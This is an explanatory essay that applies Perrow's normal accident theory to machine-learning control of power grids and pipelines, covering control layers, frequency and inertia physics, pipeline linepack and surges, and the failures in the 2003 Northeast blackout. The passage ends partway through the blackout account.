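# Machine-Learning Control of Electric Grids and Pipelines in Perrow's Theory of Accidents

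## Perrow's two axes and where he placed power grids

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents that better parts and more careful staff would not have prevented. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He published it in a 1984 book, which he later updated as *Normal Accidents* (1999). The best-known part of the theory is a chart that sorts technologies by how tightly their parts are coupled and how complexly those parts interact. The chart includes electric power grids but not oil and gas pipelines. Engineers now propose, test and in a few places use machine learning to control both, with software that has learned its behavior from data or in a simulator. Perrow's two properties can be used to examine how such software affects the kinds of accidents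 that grids and pipelines have.

### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow summarizes his theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001). He starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Failures can come from the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers therefore add safeguards such as spare parts, buffers and alarms, which handle most failures. Occasionally, two or more failures happen together and interact in a way that designers did not foresee and training did not cover. The combination defeats the safeguards, and the operators cannot tell what is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads while they are still trying to work it out.

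Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility of such an accident is part of the system's structure, though he expects these accidents to be rare. His model case is Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, had not seen what was wrong.

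Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. One or more parts fail and the consequences follow a foreseeable path, so people could have prevented the accident. In the purest system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong or was under pressure to produce more or spend less. Perrow doesn't count the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

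### The features of each axis

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Its opposite is linear interaction. Tight coupling means that processes cannot wait, follow a fixed order and have little slack, so a failure in one part soon reaches others. *Accidents, Normal* lists features of each, with their opposites, but gives no grid examples. The grid examples in the two tables below come from a chapter on the American grid in Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), and the page numbers refer to that book.

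| Complex interaction | Linear interaction | Example on a grid | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | A major link between California and the Northwest runs through one place on the Oregon border. | 215 |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | A backup server takes over an alarm program from the main server, and the program fails there too. | 212 |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A change in generation at one point changes the load on lines and generators everywhere else. | 227 |
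| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Much generating equipment is custom made, and a replacement can take months. | 213–215 |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A breaker opens, the current moves to other lines, and their breakers open in turn. | 227 |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | About 150 control operators and a multitude of automatic relays act on connected networks. | 216–218 |
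| Indirect information | Direct information | Control rooms know the state of the grid through metering and telemetry. | 217 |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Engineers disagree about whether long-distance transfers overextend the grid. | 227 |

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | Example on a grid | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays not possible | Delays possible | Power has to go into a line as soon as a plant generates it. | 226 |
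| Invariant sequences | Order can change | A generator has to be in step with the others before it feeds the grid, and has to stay in step. | 227 |
| Only one method | Alternative methods | Bulk power travels only over transmission lines, and cities have little room for new ones. | 224 |
| Little slack | Slack possible | In the 1990s US demand rose 35 percent and capacity 18 percent. | 220 |
| Buffers and redundancies designed in | Buffers and redundancies available by luck | Utilities kept spare generating capacity for surges and breakdowns. | 223 |
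| Substitutions limited and designed in | Substitutions available by luck | Utilities built lines to their neighbors as insurance against a sudden loss of power. | 231 |

The coupling table is hard to dispute. In *Keeping the Lights On*, which compares theories of accidents for power engineers, Brown (2018) bases the whole case for tight coupling on the fact that people have to produce and consume electricity at the same moment, because storing it has rarely been worth the cost.

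Every row of the complexity table has an entry, yet Perrow put grids among the linear systems. The features come in degrees, and he gives no threshold at which a system stops being linear. The same feature can also support either classification. Perrow writes on page 214 that if a single power station fails, the grid finds other sources, which looks like easy substitution. But if someone wrecks the station's custom-built equipment, substitution is very hard. He mentions one attempt at measurement, by Wolf and Berniker in the petroleum industry, but he placed grids by judgment.

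The axes are also hard to keep apart. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, since a part with close ties to many others can affect them in many ways. If that is right, it takes some effort to keep a large, tightly coupled system linear.

### The chart

On Perrow's chart, interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are at the upper right. Universities are at the lower right because they are full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled. Another teacher can stand in for an absent one, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Assembly lines are at the lower left.

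Perrow places power grids at the upper left, in the same quadrant as dams. He explains the quadrant with the example of a dam, where engineers can understand the failure of a part even if they cannot correct it, but tight coupling prevents them from stopping it from bringing down other parts. The placement implies that a grid blackout may spread fast and far, but along a path that an engineer could have traced beforehand, which would make it a very large component failure accident.

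Perrow's chart does not include pipelines, and his 2007 chapter on the grid does little to place them. On page 221 he suggests that government might set fair rates of return for oil and gas pipelines as shared facilities, but this concerns ownership and pricing. Placing a pipeline on the chart requires going back to the two lists of features.

Technologies can move on the chart. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that most systems become more linear over time by design. He gives the example of the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Systems can also become more complex and tightly coupled, because both traits often make them more efficient. For example, a chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one process to heat another, which links the two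 processes.

Safety equipment can also make a system more complex. One of the main arguments of *Normal Accidents* is that the usual precautions add parts and connections, and so may help create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. They accept the argument about redundancy, but reply that engineers can also make systems safer by decoupling them. The argument matters for learned control because promoters of learned control often present it as a safeguard.

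Perrow's recommendations depend on a third quantity, the number of people a single accident could kill. If it could kill hundreds, he wants society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. The harshest of these recommendations mostly don't apply to grids. On page 213 of the 2007 book, he estimates that a blackout of two to four days might kill one to two dozen people and cause very large economic losses.

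### The grid in the book of 2007

*Disastrous Concentration in the National Power Grid*, chapter 7 of *The Next Catastrophe*, opens with the blackout of August 14, 2003, which affected an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Perrow describes it as a series of small, partly independent errors that happened to coincide. On page 213 he concludes that "the system was tightly coupled, as well as interactively complex", which moves the grid from the dam's quadrant to the nuclear plant's.

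Six pages later Perrow is much less alarmed. He writes on page 219 that normal accidents on grids are quite rare, remarkably so given the size of the system and the demands on it. Single-point failures, such as an overload in hot weather, are much more likely. Demand was growing about twice as fast as capacity, which he considers enough to explain large failures. He writes on page 220 that a theory is needed to explain why there were so few. He is most struck by how reliable the grids were before deregulation, the American reforms of the 1990s that separated generation from transmission and opened the lines to traders.

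The rarity of system accidents in power grids does not settle whether the new placement is right. Perrow expects such accidents to be rare in complex systems and almost absent in linear ones, so a short list of them fits both quadrants. The 2003 blackout is also not a clear example of a system accident by his own standard. He reports on page 212 that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the center of it, had cut back maintenance on its transmission lines, and that lines then shorted out on trees. Elsewhere he treats this kind of cost-cutting as the mark of a preventable accident. The alarm failures and the neglected trees did interact in a way nobody had anticipated, which may be enough to make the blackout a system accident, but his reason for excluding Bhopal may count against it.

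His figures on deregulation need similar care. He counts 41 major outages in the first half of the 1990s, affecting an average of 355,000 customers, and 58 in the second half, affecting an average of 410,000. Each count covers only five years, spare capacity was shrinking anyway during the decade, and he concedes on page 246 that it would take two or three decades to estimate deregulation's effect on reliability. The mechanism he describes is more persuasive than the counts. Utilities had built the lines connecting their systems for emergencies, and traders then used those lines all the time. On page 232 he quotes the physics writer Eric Lerner, who held that the new rules made the system more tightly coupled and control more diffuse. If Lerner was right, a grid's position on the chart depends on how people run it as well as on what they built, and a change in control methods could shift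 it.

Dulac and colleagues disagree with both of Perrow's placements. They criticize a rival school, the high-reliability researchers, who study organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents and who had included the managers of utility grids among their cases. Dulac and colleagues say the systems in these studies are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. They argue this in detail for air traffic control and aircraft carriers but offer no separate argument for grids. Their claim about coupling is hard to reconcile with a grid's need to match production and consumption at every instant.

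Their point about complexity is better. The high-reliability researchers themselves reported that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, and a system that its operators know that well is not interactively complex. So the disagreement over the grid's position on the complexity axis is largely about how well operators understand the grid, which learned control directly affects.

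### Amin's intelligent agents

Perrow came close to discussing machine-learning control of grids in 2007. On pages 217 and 218 he describes the ideas of Massoud Amin, then an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund. Amin started from the premise that no central authority could monitor and manage all the grid's interactions in real time. In 2000, control centers still did much of their coordination by telephone.

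Amin proposed giving each component its own "intelligent agent". Sensors, actuators and microprocessors would turn every generator, transformer and bus (the conductor in a substation where lines meet) into a kind of stationary robot. A bus, for example, would keep its voltage and power flow within limits while taking account of what the agents at other components were doing. The agents would adapt to changing conditions and improve with experience. Perrow compares them to voice-recognition programs, which get better as they encounter slightly different contexts. This was an early proposal for learned control, though Amin spread the learning across many small devices, while many later designs put it in one program.

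In *Management of Precursors to Catastrophe*, slides for a meeting at the National Academy of Engineering, Amin (2002) wrote that intelligent controls could have prevented the blackout of August 1996 by shedding 0.4 percent of the load, which means deliberately cutting off that share of consumption. Perrow describes a failure that year that reached eleven US states and two Canadian provinces. Amin's figure was calculated in hindsight, and a controller on the day would have had to recognize the danger in time and pick the right load to drop. Amin's research initiative also covered oil and gas pipelines.

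Perrow was sympathetic to Amin's agents but concluded that they "can be programmed to commit fraud" (p. 239). His example is from May 1999, when a trader at the energy company Enron scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a 15-megawatt path in California (p. 238). The state automatically offered to pay suppliers to take power off an overloaded line, and the price of electricity rose 70 percent that afternoon. A human operator happened to be watching and telephoned to ask whether the order was a mistake. Perrow still ends the chapter by asking for more investment in such devices and stricter regulation of the traders (p. 247).

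He does not apply his own list of features to these agents, and the result would have been mixed. Many agents, each adapting to what the others do, are multiple and interacting controls almost by definition. Because they keep learning, no engineer has written down how they will behave next year. On the other hand, they would seem to ease a dilemma that Perrow considered close to insoluble. Tight coupling calls for centralized decisions, because events are fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, but complex interaction calls for decentralized decisions, because only people near the fault can make sense of it. Agents at every bus would be both fast and close to the fault, though they might not be able to make sense of it.

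### Learned controllers and the question they raise

A learned controller is a control rule that engineers fit to data, or that a training program finds by trial and error in a simulator, rather than one that engineers write out. The main kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the controller for the results of its actions over many simulated or real episodes. At each step the controller receives measurements, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*, such as raising a plant's output. It then receives a reward *r*, a number that might be high when the frequency stays on target and low when a line overloads. Training adjusts the controller's internal parameters to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Engineers can read a written rule, such as "if the current in this line exceeds a set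 value for a set time, open the breaker." An optimizer uses an explicit model of the grid's equations and limits to solve for the cheapest permitted action each time it runs, so engineers can check the answer against those limits. A learned controller answers quickly because most of the computation happens during training. But its choices depend on thousands or millions of fitted numbers, which makes them hard to explain, and nothing guarantees a sensible answer in conditions unlike those of its training.

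There is little dispute that the grid is tightly coupled, and a controller that lets operators run lines closer to their limits would use up slack and tighten the coupling further. The effect of learned control on the horizontal axis, from linear to complex interaction, is less certain. Identical controllers in many substations could share one blind spot, which would be a common-mode connection, and operators who watch a controller they cannot read have one more source of indirect information. Yet a controller that takes over several clumsy manual adjustments might leave fewer controls to interact, much as the jet engine has fewer moving parts to go wrong. These effects also have to be compared with the existing grid, which already had a multitude of relays, some 150 control operators and many telephones when Perrow described it in 2007.

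## Why grids and pipelines leave little time to correct an error

The time available to correct an error on a grid ranges from almost nothing to most of a day. Protection relays disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second, while planners choose a day ahead which power plants will run. Several other layers of control operate at speeds between these two. Pipelines are generally slower, but a valve that closes at the wrong moment on an oil line can leave only a minute or two to correct the error.

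Grids react quickly to a disturbance for two physical reasons, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 final report on the Northeast blackout. First, electricity moves at close to the speed of light, and grids have little storage to absorb a mismatch between supply and demand. Second, operators cannot direct alternating current the way a valve directs liquid or gas in a pipe, except with devices too expensive for general use. The current divides among all open paths, and more of it flows where resistance is lower. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

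### Frequency and the layers of control

All the conventional generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If they draw less, the frequency rises. Any device on the grid can therefore detect a shortage by measuring the local frequency, without a message from a control room.

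NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, divides balancing by time scale in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The table below uses those time scales for its four middle layers, which overlap in practice.

| Layer | Time scale | What it measures | What acts | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Current and voltage at one piece of equipment | A circuit breaker | No |
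| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Nothing | The spinning mass of the generators | No |
| Primary frequency response | 10–60 seconds | Local frequency | Governors, batteries and some large consumers | No |
| Automatic secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Frequency and flows to neighboring areas | A central computer that adjusts power plants | Yes, by overriding it |
| Manual reserves and dispatch | 10 minutes to hours | The condition of the whole grid | Operators, with the help of software | Yes |
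| Day-ahead planning | Hours to a day | Forecasts of demand, weather and outages | Planners and market software | Yes, with time to check |

A protection relay monitors a single line, transformer or generator and trips a circuit breaker when the readings look like a fault. It has to act quickly because a short circuit can throw nearby generators out of step with the rest. The European Union's 2017 regulation on running transmission systems defines the "critical fault clearing time" as the longest a fault can last without making the grid unstable. The Task Force writes that instability can develop within a few cycles, and a cycle on an American grid lasts a sixtieth of a second. The only human judgment is in the relay's settings, which engineers may have chosen years earlier. Most relays also have no information about the rest of the grid, and disconnecting an overloaded line to protect it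 may overload neighboring lines.

### The first seconds after a power plant fails

Suppose that a large power plant stops without warning. For the first moments nothing replaces its output except the energy in the other generators' spinning rotors, which slow down as they give it up. Engineers call this inertia. They describe it with a constant *H*, the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply the machines' full rated output from their own motion. If *S* is the combined rating of the machines, their stored energy is *H* × *S*. This energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1 percent drop in frequency releases about 2 percent of it. That is where the 2 in the formula for the initial rate of fall comes from:

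df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP the lost power. On a 50-hertz grid with 30 gigawatts of generators running and an *H* of 4 seconds, a sudden loss of 1.5 gigawatts makes the frequency fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 hertz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49 hertz in 3.2 seconds. By then the rotors would have lost only about 4 percent of their energy, but the grid cannot use much more of it because equipment tolerates only small departures from normal speed.

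Halving *H* halves the time, to 1.6 seconds. The time is also proportional to the size of the grid, so with the original *H*, the same failure on a grid ten times as large would take 32 seconds to have the same effect.

The permitted frequency range is narrow. For continental Europe, the EU regulation limits momentary deviations to 0.8 hertz, which the example grid would reach in 2.6 seconds. *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), reports that relays in most of the United States start cutting off customers at 59.5 hertz, less than 1 percent below normal. The threshold in Texas is 59.3 hertz. This automatic load shedding is meant to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

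Primary frequency response has to stop the fall before it gets that far. Most of it comes from governors, devices that sense a generator's speed and open its steam or water valve when the speed drops. Governors start to act within milliseconds to seconds, but the machinery they control responds slowly. According to Denholm and colleagues, most conventional sources change their output by less than 2 percent of capacity per second. Even at 2 percent, if half the plants in the example could increase their output, they would need 5 seconds to replace the missing 1.5 gigawatts. In that time, the frequency would fall by almost 0.8 hertz, close to the European limit.

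The EU regulation requires this reserve to be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe, 15 in Ireland and 10 in Great Britain. The reserve only stops the frequency from falling further, and slower layers of control have to bring it back to normal. An operator can do nothing useful in these first seconds, so people decide beforehand how much reserve to hold and which plants will provide it.

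### How inverters and batteries change the first seconds

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. These sources don't add inertia the way a large spinning generator does, so as they replace conventional plants, *H* × *S* shrinks and the frequency falls faster after a failure.

They can also respond much faster. Denholm and colleagues report that some batteries can cover their full output range in under a second. In the example, 1.5 gigawatts of batteries that ramped up evenly over one second would limit the drop to about 0.16 hertz, not counting the time they need to detect the problem. With half the inertia, the drop would be about 0.31 hertz, still much smaller than with the conventional plants and full inertia. A grid with fast devices needs less inertia, so losing inertia does not by itself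 make the grid less stable.

Large consumers can also help by agreeing to be disconnected. In Texas, relays can disconnect participating industrial customers in less than half a second. Wind turbines can draw on the energy in their spinning blades, but only briefly. In one test, a turbine raised its output by about 70 kilowatts in 0.4 seconds, but its output then fell below the starting level while the blades regained speed. Denholm and colleagues also describe a simulation of the western United States grid in which wind supplied up to 80 percent of the power at a given moment. When the wind farms did not respond, a large failure led to load shedding. When the turbines used both their blade energy and capacity they had held back, the drop in frequency was quite small.

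Batteries and wind farms can help steady the grid's frequency, but their help depends on conditions that inertia does not. A spinning rotor releases energy automatically as frequency falls, while most inverters have to measure the frequency and compute a response, and their software can be wrong. A battery also needs charge, and a wind farm can sustain extra output for more than a few seconds only if it was running below its maximum beforehand. NERC warns that faster response is not always better, because resources can interact and "bounce" in opposite directions. In Perrow's terms, batteries loosen the grid's coupling by giving it more slack, but they also increase its complexity by adding controls that can affect one another.

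### Automatic secondary control

Secondary control is the fastest layer that a control room runs. It depends on SCADA, the system operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. Most SCADA systems collect readings one after another every two to six seconds, so the readings on the screen are slightly old and were taken at slightly different times. NERC considers this good enough for balancing supply and demand, but it is far too slow for stopping a fault that develops in a few AC cycles.

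A central computer uses these readings to calculate the area control error, which measures how far one operator's area is from meeting its obligations. Apart from small corrections, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

*B* is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that shows how much the area should help when the frequency is off. In NERC's example, an area has arranged to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310. *B* is −50 and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts more because it is importing more than it arranged to, even though the frequency is slightly high.

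The computer sends signals to power plants to push this error back toward zero. ENTSO-E (2018), the association of European transmission operators, found that national rules gave plants between 2 and 15 minutes to deliver the full amount requested. An operator has time to override the signals, but someone first has to notice that a stream of small, plausible adjustments is wrong.

### Operators, the state estimator and the N-1 rule

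Over a period of minutes, people can act on the grid as a whole, provided they know what condition it is in. SCADA alone does not give them this, because some readings are missing and others are wrong. A state estimator is software that computes the present condition of the whole grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. It looks for the set of voltages *x*, with a magnitude and a phase angle at every bus, that makes this sum as small as possible:

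J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Each zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is its predicted value if the voltages are *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, which is used to give accurate meters more weight. A reading that stays far from its predicted value is probably faulty, and the software can discard it. The method needs a correct list of the lines in service. If a line has opened and the list still shows it closed, the equations no longer match the grid, and the estimate may be wrong or the calculation may fail.

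Operators then use the estimate to run a contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each element in turn. They are checking that the grid could survive the loss of any single element, a requirement called the N-1 rule. Suppose two parallel lines supply a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts in an emergency. Under the N-1 rule they may carry only 1,000 megawatts between them, which keeps half their capacity as a buffer so that either line could take over the whole load.

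Once one of the lines fails, the grid has no buffer against another failure. The American policy that the Task Force describes gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, mainly by changing how much each generator produced. A second failure before they finish could start a cascade. Some areas therefore prepare for two losses at once, for example where lines share a tower that lightning could strike.

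Overloaded lines usually allow some time. The metal heats up, stretches and sags, and operators can often reduce the flow before the line touches a tree. They also have reserves that they call up by hand. *Optimizer Autopilot*, a project page from the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid, explains that the control room uses manual reserves first and keeps the automatic ones for critical situations. But it adds that staff have hardly any time for manual analysis on a busy day, and Swissgrid now has artificial intelligence activate this balancing energy.

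Day-ahead planning allows much more time to correct an error. Planners forecast demand, choose which plants to start, and test the schedule against possible failures. If it looks wrong, they can reject it and compute another. Hourly dispatch and the faster layers then correct for forecast errors. An uncaught error can still do harm the next day, for example if the grid needs a plant that is off and takes many hours to start.

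### Storage and interchangeable generators

The grid is more tightly coupled because it has little storage, but Brown, an electrical engineer, points out that interchangeable generators loosen the coupling. When demand is low, a customer cannot tell hydropower from coal power.

When demand is high, as on a hot afternoon, almost every plant is already running and there may be little left to substitute. The replacement also has to be where the lines can carry its power, and it has to be ready in time. A plant that needs ten minutes to start loosens the coupling among the slower layers but cannot help in the first three seconds.

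Batteries weaken Brown's argument that grids are tightly coupled because storage is scarce. By 2021 companies were connecting the first battery plants of about a gigawatt-hour. With enough inverters, that much energy could replace the 1.5 gigawatts in the earlier example for 40 minutes, long enough to start other plants. But a grid that consumes 30 gigawatts would use it up in two minutes. Today's batteries give operators useful extra time after a single failure and can shift some solar power from noon to the evening, but they can't supply a large grid through a week of little wind.

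The slack also depends on how owners use the batteries. An owner who sells the stored energy every evening may have an empty battery when a plant fails at night, unless the grid operator has paid the owner to keep some charge in reserve.

### Gas pipelines

Because gas can be compressed, a gas pipeline stores gas as well as carrying it. The gas stored under pressure in the pipe, called linepack, acts as a buffer between supply and demand. When customers take out more than suppliers put in, the pressure falls slowly, and deliveries can continue until it gets too low.

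The gas stored in a pipeline, called linepack, can cover a shortfall in supply for minutes or hours. As a rough example, a pipe 100 kilometers long and 1 meter across has a volume of about 78,500 cubic meters. If its average pressure falls by 10 bar, it releases about 785,000 cubic meters of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. That gas lasts almost eight hours if customers take 100,000 cubic meters an hour more than suppliers deliver. If the line normally carries a million cubic meters an hour and the supply stops completely, it lasts about 47 minutes. A longer line has more linepack, and a line already near its minimum pressure has very little to spare.

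This is very loose coupling compared with the three seconds on the example grid. An operator who sees a strange instruction from a controller usually has time to telephone the compressor station. But the linepack can hide a mistake for hours, and refilling the pipe also takes time.

### Liquid pipelines

Oil and fuels barely compress, so the pipe has almost no such buffer. A change in flow instead produces a pressure surge. If a valve at the end of a line closes quickly, the liquid next to it stops first, then the liquid behind that, and so on back up the pipe. The boundary between moving and stationary liquid travels at the wave speed *a*. In each second it stops a length *a* of liquid, and the force needed to remove that liquid's momentum appears as extra pressure:

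Δp = ρ × a × Δv

Here ρ is the density and Δv is the change in velocity. For oil at 850 kilograms per cubic meter, a wave speed of 1,000 meters per second and a drop in flow velocity of 1 meter per second, the surge is 850,000 pascals, or 8.5 bar. This adds to the pressure already in the pipe, so a line running near its limit could burst. The wave takes about 100 seconds to travel 100 kilometers, and friction weakens it on the way.

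Closing the valve a little more slowly doesn't help much on a long line. The pressure at the valve starts to ease only when the wave has reached the far end and its reflection has returned, which takes 200 seconds on this line, so a valve that closes over one minute can still produce nearly the full surge. Operators at the next pump station have a minute or two to react, but the surge reaches the pipe beside the valve without that delay, so relief valves and automatic pump shutdowns have to protect it.

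Liquid pipelines have a great advantage over grids because operators can stop them. If the pumps shut down in the right order, the oil stays where it is, and customers can draw on storage tanks, often for days. Perrow would call this loose coupling, since the process can be delayed. A grid operator who distrusts the controls doesn't have this option, because stopping the grid causes a blackout.

### Judging a controller by its layer

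How tightly a grid or pipeline is coupled depends on the layer of control as much as on the technology. If software proposes tomorrow's schedule for power plants, planners can compare it with a conventional calculation and reject it. They have no time to do this with a controller that sets a battery's output from one second to the next, so its designers have to find the errors before they connect it or give it limits that work without human help. A bad command on a gas pipeline may be harmless for an hour, but a fast valve on an oil pipeline needs automatic protection whether a person or software gives the command.

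A controller that makes decisions slowly can still cause an accident that unfolds quickly. A schedule that replaces many conventional plants with wind and solar power may be cheap and satisfy every forecast, yet leave so little inertia that there is half as much time to respond to the next failure. Denholm and colleagues describe how Texas operators monitor inertia for this reason and can keep certain generators running to maintain it. Tests of a controller for day-ahead planning or dispatch should also simulate the sudden loss of a large plant under the schedules it produces, and measure how far the frequency falls.

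## How the 2003 Northeast and 2025 Iberian blackouts spread

A cascade is a sequence of outages in which each makes the next more likely. Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 300 megawatts. Each line carries 100 megawatts and has a limit of 140. When a fault disconnects one line, the other two carry 150 each. That is only 7 percent over the limit, so several minutes may pass before one of them heats up and sags into a tree, or a relay disconnects it. The last line then carries 300 megawatts, more than twice its limit, and its relay disconnects it almost at once.

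The longer operators wait, the more customers they have to cut off. After the first fault, they could save the remaining lines by disconnecting 20 megawatts of load. After the second, they would have to disconnect 160 megawatts within seconds. The N-1 rule would have forbidden the starting load, since any two of the lines can carry only 280 megawatts. But a grid that meets the rule can fail in the same way if it loses two lines in a row. At 270 megawatts, it survives the first fault with 135 on each remaining line. The next fault puts all 270 on the last line unless operators have reduced the load first.

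In the Northeast blackout of August 14, 2003, operators had an hour after the first important line failure before automatic equipment took over. In the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, operators had about 20 seconds after the first large disconnection.

### The state estimator on August 14, 2003

The afternoon was hot, but demand in FirstEnergy's Ohio area peaked at 12,165 megawatts, well below the record of 13,299. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated the grid as it stood at 15:05 and found that the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. By 16:12 much of the Northeast had lost power. The blackout reached eight states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 megawatts of load in an area of about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

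FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored FirstEnergy and several other utilities as their regional coordinator. Operators in both control rooms should have seen the trouble coming, but both rooms lost their main warning tools that day, for unrelated reasons.

Johnson, in *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure*, reconstructs what happened at MISO. At 12:15 its state estimator produced a result with too large an error. A line belonging to another utility had failed, and MISO had no data link to update the line's status in the software. To look for the cause, an operator switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the line's status by hand and had a good result by 13:00 and a good contingency analysis by 13:07. He then went to lunch without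 switching the trigger back on.

Colleagues noticed at 14:40 that the estimator was not running, but it failed again when they restarted it. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02, and its status did not reach MISO automatically either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but the MISO operator wrongly insisted that it was in service. MISO learned that the line was out only when it telephoned PJM, the neighboring coordinator, after 15:30. The Task Force puts the estimator's next successful run at 15:41. Johnson counts the tools as out of use until 16:04, when MISO obtained a good contingency analysis, two minutes before the fast phase of the blackout began.

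MISO received a signal when FirstEnergy's first major line failed at 15:05. Its screens showed this as a change in the position of some circuit breakers, and an operator would have had to look up which line they belonged to. MISO's staff discovered the failure that evening when they reviewed the log.

### The silent alarm failure

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped at 14:14. It had failed before in other ways, but this time nothing in the control room showed that it had stopped. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* reports that the cause was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes act in a particular order. Engineers at the manufacturer, GE Energy, took about eight weeks to find it. Two processes had gained permission to write to the same data at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only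 within a window of milliseconds, so the engineers had to slow the system down to reproduce it. According to GE, the product had been in use for more than three million hours without triggering the error.

With the alarm program stuck, unprocessed events piled up until the main server failed at 14:41. The backup server took over all of its programs, including the stuck alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. A backup server is good protection against hardware failure, but it didn't help here because the fault was in software that both servers ran. With both servers down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three.

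The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked or tell them that the servers had failed.

Most of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to MISO and neighboring utilities. An operator paging through the displays one by one could have found the open lines, but nobody had a reason to look, because on a normal day the absence of alarms means that all is well. Utilities can set up an alarm system to alert operators when it fails, but the Task Force found that FirstEnergy's had no such function.

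### An hour of warnings

FirstEnergy lost three major lines in 36 minutes.

| Time | Line (345 kilovolts) | Load, as share of emergency rating | When FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | The company says soon after 15:36, but investigators found no sign of it before the blackout |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | By 15:56 |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% | 15:45 |

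Unlike the lines in the three-line example, none of these lines was above its emergency limit. Each hit a tree that had grown into the space below it. Lines sag when hot, and the load that shifted from Harding-Chamberlin made Hanna-Juniper sag further, but investigators blamed the height of the trees. The load on Star-South Canton then jumped from 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating and stayed there for ten minutes before the line failed.

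People telephoned FirstEnergy's control room with reports of trouble throughout. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility, asked about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected itself. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and let the matter drop. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site, and FirstEnergy again said it saw no problem. A minute later AEP's own staff decided to treat their recording as a fluke. From 15:35 power plants reported voltage spikes. The operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last time to warn that the plant was close to shutting down. A tree-trimming crew that had watched the Hanna-Juniper line fail reported it at 15:45, but named a different line, which the control room could see was carrying power.

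The operators together had enough information to work out what was happening, but they rarely shared it. One sat across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The company had never used a simulator to train them for emergencies. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms had stopped working, one of them told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Even then, several people in the room thought the fault was on AEP's network.

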